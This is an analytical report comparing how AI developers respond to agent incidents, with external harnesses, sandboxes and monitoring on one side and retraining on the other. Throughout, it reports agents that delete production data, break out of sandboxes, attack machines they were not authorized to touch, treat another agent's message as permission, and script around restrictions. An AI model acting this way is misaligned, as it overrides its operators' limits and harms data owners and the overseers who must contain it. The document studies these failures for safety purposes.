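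A model needs more access to do real work, as when the shop asks its agent to delete closed accounts from the production database. OpenAI therefore confines a model most tightly while it has no users, and loosens the restrictions as the model becomes able to do real damage. The developer then has to rely on the layers that depend on the model's conduct, whether or not it is ready to trust them.

A developer can therefore distrust a model in March and trust the same model in June without contradiction. Customers learn most from the developer's decision to release the model and the access it grants. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra rather than release it.

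OpenAI's second lesson from July is that it should not rely on sandboxing alone either. A sandbox holds against a careless or confused model, but a model that is capable and persistent enough may find an unknown weakness and get out. The sandbox's strength therefore depends partly on whether the model is disposed to look for weaknesses. This qualifies the usual view that a model can disobey a prompt but not escape a sandbox.

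OpenAI's latest addition, introduced on 9 November, is Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI work across the company. The Chinese news site IT Home reports that Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to have built its own switch. A developer needs such a system if it expects its other protections to fail occasionally. Control Room does not prevent the first harmful step, and the agent at PocketOS needed less than 35 seconds to delete everything.

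### Anthropic's measures and the misconfigured tests

After its own models broke into systems during security tests, Anthropic said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's response also combined an initial stop with changes to training. Both companies suspect that training had rewarded models for cheating, and both now reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. Their agreement makes this explanation more plausible, although they face similar pressures and read each other's reports, so their conclusions are not independent.

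Anthropic, Google and Meta have all attributed incidents of this kind to misconfigured test environments, which should have been closed off from the real world but which someone had left connected to it.

This may well fully explain how the harm became possible. Whether it also explains the model's conduct depends on what information the model had. Suppose a tester tells an agent that every machine it can reach is part of the exercise, but one belongs to a stranger, and the agent attacks it. If nothing about the machine looked unusual, the agent made a reasonable mistake. The right fix is then to repair the configuration, and retraining the model might only make it too cautious.

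Suppose the machine holds recent emails from real people and the name of a company that the agent can look up. A careful agent would stop and ask, so an agent that carries on has shown poor judgement, whether or not the connection should have been open. Closing the connection doesn't change the agent, and nearly every product has a connection open on purpose.

Some of the known details point to the second situation. Mythos 5 repeatedly insisted that the real internet was a simulation, which suggests that it had met evidence to the contrary. At OpenAI, some agents saw the problem, as their reasoning shows. One noted that its attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but went ahead to reach its goal. Others found the same opportunity, called it unethical and left. All of them had the same gaps in the sandbox, so the gaps can't explain the difference. It may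 have come from chance, or from what each agent had read just before.

In the clearest example, an agent had stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then told it to go, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. No setting in the test environment made another agent's message count as permission. OpenAI plans to address this problem directly by training models to distrust such instructions.

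Anthropic, too, looked beyond misconfiguration, testing its models again and reconsidering their training. An outsider who had read only its first explanation would have expected it to repair the test environment and leave Claude unchanged. For Google and Meta, the question is likewise whether they report testing how the model behaves when it finds a connection that should not be there, in addition to repairing the environment. If they don't, they may have concluded that the model acted reasonably, or they may not have examined its behavior.

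### What the specifications add

Both companies have published what they expect of their models, so their fixes can be compared with those expectations. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, which includes the tools it may use, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must stop for approval. Instructions that arrive through a tool have no authority by default. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, when it meets an obstacle such as a refused permission, to beware of reasoning that conveniently favours finishing the task and to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. Claude may report that it can't do the task, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard.

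These norms cover most of what went wrong. Months before the security incidents became public, Anthropic had described almost exactly the error that Mythos 5 made. So both companies already had written rules, which supports their decisions to change the training.

According to its Model Spec, OpenAI expects the finished model to respect its limits by itself. It uses the sandbox while it can't count on the model to do so. Its most visible fixes, the offline world and the compulsory monitoring, show which layer OpenAI depends on at present, but they are a poor guide to where it thinks the norm of staying in bounds belongs.

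A specification is stronger evidence when the company tests its models against it, because a company can publish an ideal without doing much to reach it. One group of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 checks whether the model follows the principles of the Model Spec. A customer could in principle compare those results across models and see whether the restrictions loosen as the scores rise.

Anthropic's fix doesn't fit its constitution perfectly. In that document, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious. But it now favours training tasks that reward Claude only for accepting an obstacle, which is closer to following a rule than to using judgement. A programmer who forgot to give the agent access to a file might be glad if it found a harmless alternative, but a model trained on these tasks may stop and report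 the problem instead. Anthropic seems more willing to accept some unnecessary stopping now than when it left these tasks out of Mythos 5's training.

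## Do fixes across many incidents point to one layer?

Replit, Railway, OpenAI and Anthropic all published enough about their agents' mishaps for outsiders to compare the fault with the fix. Companies that publish this much may not be typical, so studies of many incidents or many developers are a useful check. Some of these studies cover the remedies companies chose, while others cover the remedies that could have worked or the ones practitioners recommend. These can differ, because a company may choose a fix that would not have prevented its accident, and engineers may recommend a safeguard they don't use themselves.

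### Which remedies did companies choose?

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI incidents. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to list what anyone had done in response, and it found at least one measure in 6,893 articles. The model then sorted the measures into 32 kinds of response, with up to five per article, for a total of 23,994 labels.

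Of the 32 kinds, 23 came from an MIT list drawn from published frameworks. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine from the articles, including removing a feature, limiting where a system may be used, lawsuits, compensation and denial. These nine account for 9,629 labels, or 40% of the total. The study reports this share as 67%, which is the ratio of those labels to the 14,365 labels for the older kinds.

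The 40% combines switched-off features with court orders and refunds, and the remaining 60% includes both work on a model's alignment and changes to a company's board. We therefore can't tell from either figure how often companies put technical restrictions on a product, changed a model or reorganized their staff.

Companies in the collection often respond in several ways at once, with about 3.5 labels per article. GPT-5-mini extracted nine measures from one Daily Mail article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. They included apologizing, removing more than 50 channels, tightening enforcement and starting to use machine learning to find harmful videos. One of the nine was only YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it finds such videos, so a company that announces a lot may appear to have done more than it has.

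The collection is a weak guide to fixes for agents. Popchanovska and colleagues do not count agents separately, and their databases also cover recommendation systems, self-driving cars and facial recognition. None of the 32 kinds is specifically a change to a system prompt. The study counts articles rather than incidents, so a famous incident may count many times, and journalists mostly hear about fixes that companies announce. The researchers checked 300 of the classified texts by hand. They also found that rewording GPT-5-mini's instructions changed the shares by only 1 to 3%, which shows that the labels are stable, though they could still be consistently wrong. The study records what people did, not whether it worked, despite its title.

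### What goes wrong when agents act?

Other collections cover only agents, but they record causes rather than fixes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents by root cause. Coding agents account for 67, the largest group. The last column of the table is an inference from each cause, not part of the study.

| Root cause | Incidents | Fix that the label suggests |
|---|---|---|
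| Untrusted instruction, as in prompt injection | 82 | Filters, a sandbox, or training to ignore such text |
| Unchecked authority: a high-impact action without the check a human process would require | 27 | An approval step or narrower permissions |
| Goal overreach: the agent left its scope | 27 | Training, or a classifier that checks authorization |
| Wrong target: the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount | 25 | Separate environments, or training to check first |
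| Untrusted component: a tool that was malicious or changed after approval | 21 | Control over which tools the agent can load |
| Four rarer causes | 17 | Varies |

The causes do not point to one layer. The largest group involves instructions from outsiders, and a limit meant to stop attackers shows little about how far a developer trusts its model in ordinary work. Unchecked authority, goal overreach and wrong targets are closer to the shop's case and together account for 79 incidents.

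The labels also partly determine the remedy. "Unchecked authority" describes a missing check, while "goal overreach" describes the agent's conduct, and many incidents, such as the deletion at PocketOS, fit both. Two people chose the labels from summaries of the reports. One of the study's authors then read 30 incidents and agreed with every label, which suggests the labeling was consistent but doesn't show that each incident had only one cause.

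Sometimes the fault lies in the task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) identifies six incidents in which the agent could not finish its task within the permitted scope and the developers named this as a cause. In runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed. A developer can fix such a task without changing the agent's restrictions or the model, but this won't teach the agent to accept failure the next time.

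Halamish and Tokarev (2026) give larger numbers in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They work for Cyera, which sells security products for agents and so benefits if customers think the danger is great. From 7,246 public records they confirmed 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. They count 65 deletions and blame most on coding agents that worked without confirmation steps. Their main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, so each category's share is unreliable. The common claim that deletions are frequent is believable, but we can't tell how frequent they are from these numbers.

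Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took an action, and 81 of those actions (24%) caused real harm. They warn that the 24% does not measure the risk a company takes when it starts to use an agent, because it depends on which records they collected, and many of the others are demonstrations by researchers.

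### Which remedies could have worked?

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, including the Replit database deletion, and asked whether the harness could have prevented the harm. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly mitigated 11. They attributed only one mainly to the model's goals, an incident involving CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

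Ng and colleagues conclude that safety should be a "runtime contract", a set of conditions that the harness enforces while the agent works. One part of the contract blocks dangerous actions, and the other requires evidence before the harness accepts that a task is complete. In the shop's case, the harness could compare the database before and after the cleanup and reject the agent's report if anything other than test accounts had disappeared. This check would expose a false report but not save the records. They acknowledge this, and say that preventing the damage requires an earlier permission check, sandbox or human approval.

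They give several reasons for not relying on training. Training rewards an approximation of what people want, and a model can learn to exploit the difference without anyone noticing. Violations of a formal rule, by contrast, are visible, and people can fix the rule within hours. Training also covers a limited set of situations, while users keep bringing new ones. Finally, a model's dispositions can fail, so the developer needs a second line of defence.

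The last reason is the most convincing, but it is a reason to have several layers, and the harness needs backup too. One of Ng and colleagues' examples of a formal rule is a permission system that requires a person to approve commands. The rule may be exact, but Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Ng and colleagues concede that classifiers share some of the weaknesses of a trained model, though in narrower areas that are easier to monitor. Their survey also ends before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox through a weakness the company didn't know about.

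The figure of 40 out of 52 also rests on judgements about what a harness would have done, and after an accident it is easy to think of a rule that would have stopped it. The people who made these judgements were arguing for harnesses. They define the harness broadly, as everything outside the model that connects it to the world, including output filters and human oversight. The 40 cases therefore do not point to one layer even if every judgement is right.

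Many of the cases also differ from the shop's. The survey sorts incidents by type of attack and begins with Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that could not delete a database. Ng and colleagues also discuss cases of chatbots that invented facts.

Finally, showing that one layer could have prevented an incident does not show that another would have failed. The survey did not ask separately whether a better-behaved model would also have prevented each one. For four cases in the paper, the answers might look like this:

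| Case | Check outside the model | Could better conduct by the model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted live data during a freeze | A permission rule or a separate database | Yes, by keeping to the freeze |
| ChatGPT invented six court decisions, which a New York lawyer cited | A lookup of every citation | Yes, by not inventing them |
| A malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data | Filters on incoming and outgoing text | Yes, by ignoring the hidden instructions |
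| Samsung engineers pasted secret source code into ChatGPT | A filter on data leaving the company | No, because the code had already left |

Either remedy could have prevented three of the four incidents. Ng and colleagues write that the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in every case they use to introduce the problem, including Replit's. That is hard to accept in Replit's case, because an agent trained to respect the freeze would have left the data alone. The survey supports the weaker conclusion that outside checks were missing or inadequate in many incidents where they could have helped.

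*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies six ways AI causes harm, including misuse, attacks, failures of the AI itself and failures of human oversight. It argues that no single approach can prevent them all, a conclusion that fits the cases better.

Ng and colleagues also looked at the features of 12 agent systems. Eleven record what the agent's tools return and nine record its changes to files, but only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and a benchmark, document a check that must succeed before the system accepts the work. Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex document no such check. The audit covers only documented features, but it suggests that makers of agents often rely on the model to report its work truthfully and on the user to check the report, even when the harness already holds much of the evidence.

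### Where does the research go?

Companies often respond to incidents with limits outside the model, but researchers write far more about training. Ng and colleagues classified the titles of 28,560 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that 8 to 12 times as many alignment papers concerned training (about 58 to 64%) as concerned protections around a finished model (5 to 8%).

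The estimate is rough because titles show only part of a paper's content and some conference lists were incomplete. The choice of conferences matters more, because machine learning conferences attract research on training, while engineers may describe a new sandbox in product documentation or at a security conference. Ng and colleagues note that several well-known protections appeared mainly in technical reports and documentation.

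Even if the ratio is accurate, it does not show that researchers expect training to be enough. They may study training more because it is less understood, while programmers have been restricting access to databases for decades. The balance may also have changed since 2025. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large body of work on harnesses. Its open problems include improving a harness without making it worse elsewhere, and human oversight of dangerous actions. A developer that moves a norm from the model into the harness still has to solve problems like these.

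### What do people who build agents recommend?

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 other builders. One recommendation from the interviews was to enforce high-risk constraints "below the prompt layer", by intercepting tool calls, giving the agent as little access as possible, using a sandbox and requiring a person's authorization. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this practice as effective.

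The 80.8% measures respondents' opinion of such constraints, not the share of incidents they prevent or the share of respondents who use them. Respondents rated each practice on a scale from "very ineffective" to "essential" or answered that they didn't know. Since 80.8% of 80 is not a whole number, the percentage must leave some respondents out. The question also combined several measures, so a respondent who thought sandboxes worked but approval prompts didn't could still have given a high rating.

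The interviews show why the builders want these limits. One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour in a live system writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. Another described thousands of sub-agents that ran out of room for their instructions, forgot them and deleted a user's home directory. A rule in the prompt would have been little help in either case, because the first agent was already working around a restriction and the sub-agents had lost their instructions.

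Two other practices scored slightly higher: writing recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions for the agent (83.8%) and having the agent pause and ask a person when it lacks information (83.5%). These address missing knowledge rather than dangerous actions, so the ratings don't conflict. But the first relies on the model to use the instructions well, and the second may rely on the model to notice when it doesn't know something. The same builders apparently want hard limits for some purposes and rely on the model for others.

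The survey's 12 practices did not include training a model to respect limits, so the results cannot show that builders prefer permissions to training. Many builders could not have chosen training anyway. Teams usually started with an existing model and tried prompting before more expensive changes, and only five of the 20 interviewees worked on training models.

Builders also don't always follow their own advice. "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one interviewee said. The lack of a sandbox may therefore reflect a developer's haste rather than trust in the model.

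### Two interpretations

One interpretation of the pattern is that developers do not trust models to uphold norms whose violation does serious or lasting harm. They may let a model decide how to write a function, but they want program code to decide whether the model can delete a customer's database. This interpretation fits the repairs at Replit and Railway and the advice of the builders Lyu and colleagues surveyed. Ng and colleagues reason that training cannot guarantee how a model will behave, however capable it becomes, and that for some actions even one failure is unacceptable.

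The other interpretation is that developers use external limits because they are quick to add, and expect trained judgement to handle whatever the limits do not cover. A permission rule added after an incident is then a temporary measure while other people work on the underlying problem. This interpretation fits the training that OpenAI and Anthropic did alongside their restrictions, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even though Codex had a sandbox and a reviewer.

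No one seems to argue for the second interpretation as explicitly as Ng and colleagues argue for the harness. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI come closest. They hope for agents that companies can trust with an employee's permissions, because fixed limits either block useful work or lead to approval fatigue. But they wrote this while releasing a product that limits current agents.

Some builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues make a related argument, having found that rules and fallbacks written for a weak model can hold back a stronger one. One called such mechanisms "shackles". Lyu and colleagues recommend separating the parts of a harness that will last from those that only compensate for a model's current weaknesses, and 67.9% of respondents rated this effective. However, the interviewees were talking mostly about performance. The study also recommends enforced limits for high-risk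 actions and does not suggest removing them when a better model arrives.

### Observations that would separate them

The most useful evidence would come from consequential tasks where no external limit can express the rule the agent should follow. One example is deleting closed accounts from the shop's production database when some customers' requests are ambiguous. A developer that doesn't trust the model with such rules would have a person check each deletion, or advise against using the agent for the task. If the developer instead expects the model's judgement to cover what external limits can't, it would let the agent decide and ask only about unclear cases.

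Other observations would also help:

| Observation | If developers do not trust models with consequential norms | If limits are a fast first step |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining becomes as quick and cheap as a new rule | They still add the rule and keep it | They retrain and add fewer rules |
| A new model does much better in tests of conduct | They keep the limits on irreversible actions | They loosen some of those limits for the same users and tasks |
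| A model behaves badly but the sandbox contains it | They may release it with the sandbox | They delay it or train it further |

No single row settles the question, since cost, neglect or legal exposure could also explain these choices. The comparison should also follow the same norm across incidents, because a company can reasonably let a model decide when to commit code but never let it delete backups.

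Incident collections are a poor source for these observations. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* notes that a report written after harm records the attempt that succeeded. It usually leaves out the times when an agent considered a harmful step and decided against it. One exception is a report about an Anthropic research model that stopped its attack after realizing the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its task. Even that report exists because the model had already done something wrong.

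Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers' agents each have 1,000 opportunities to exceed their instructions. The first developer's agents decline 980 times on their own, program code blocks 18 attempts, and two cause harm. The second developer's agents decline only 600 times, code blocks 398 attempts, and two again cause harm. Each developer then closes its two gaps with new permission rules. An incident collection would contain two cases and two permission fixes for each developer, even though the first relies mainly on its model's dispositions and the second relies much more on code.

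Developers could publish all three counts. They already log blocked actions, and OpenAI released such figures for Auto-review. Counting how often an agent held back on its own is harder, because there is often nothing to log. A developer could estimate the number by running the agent in a simulation without the usual limits, though agents may behave differently when they suspect a test.
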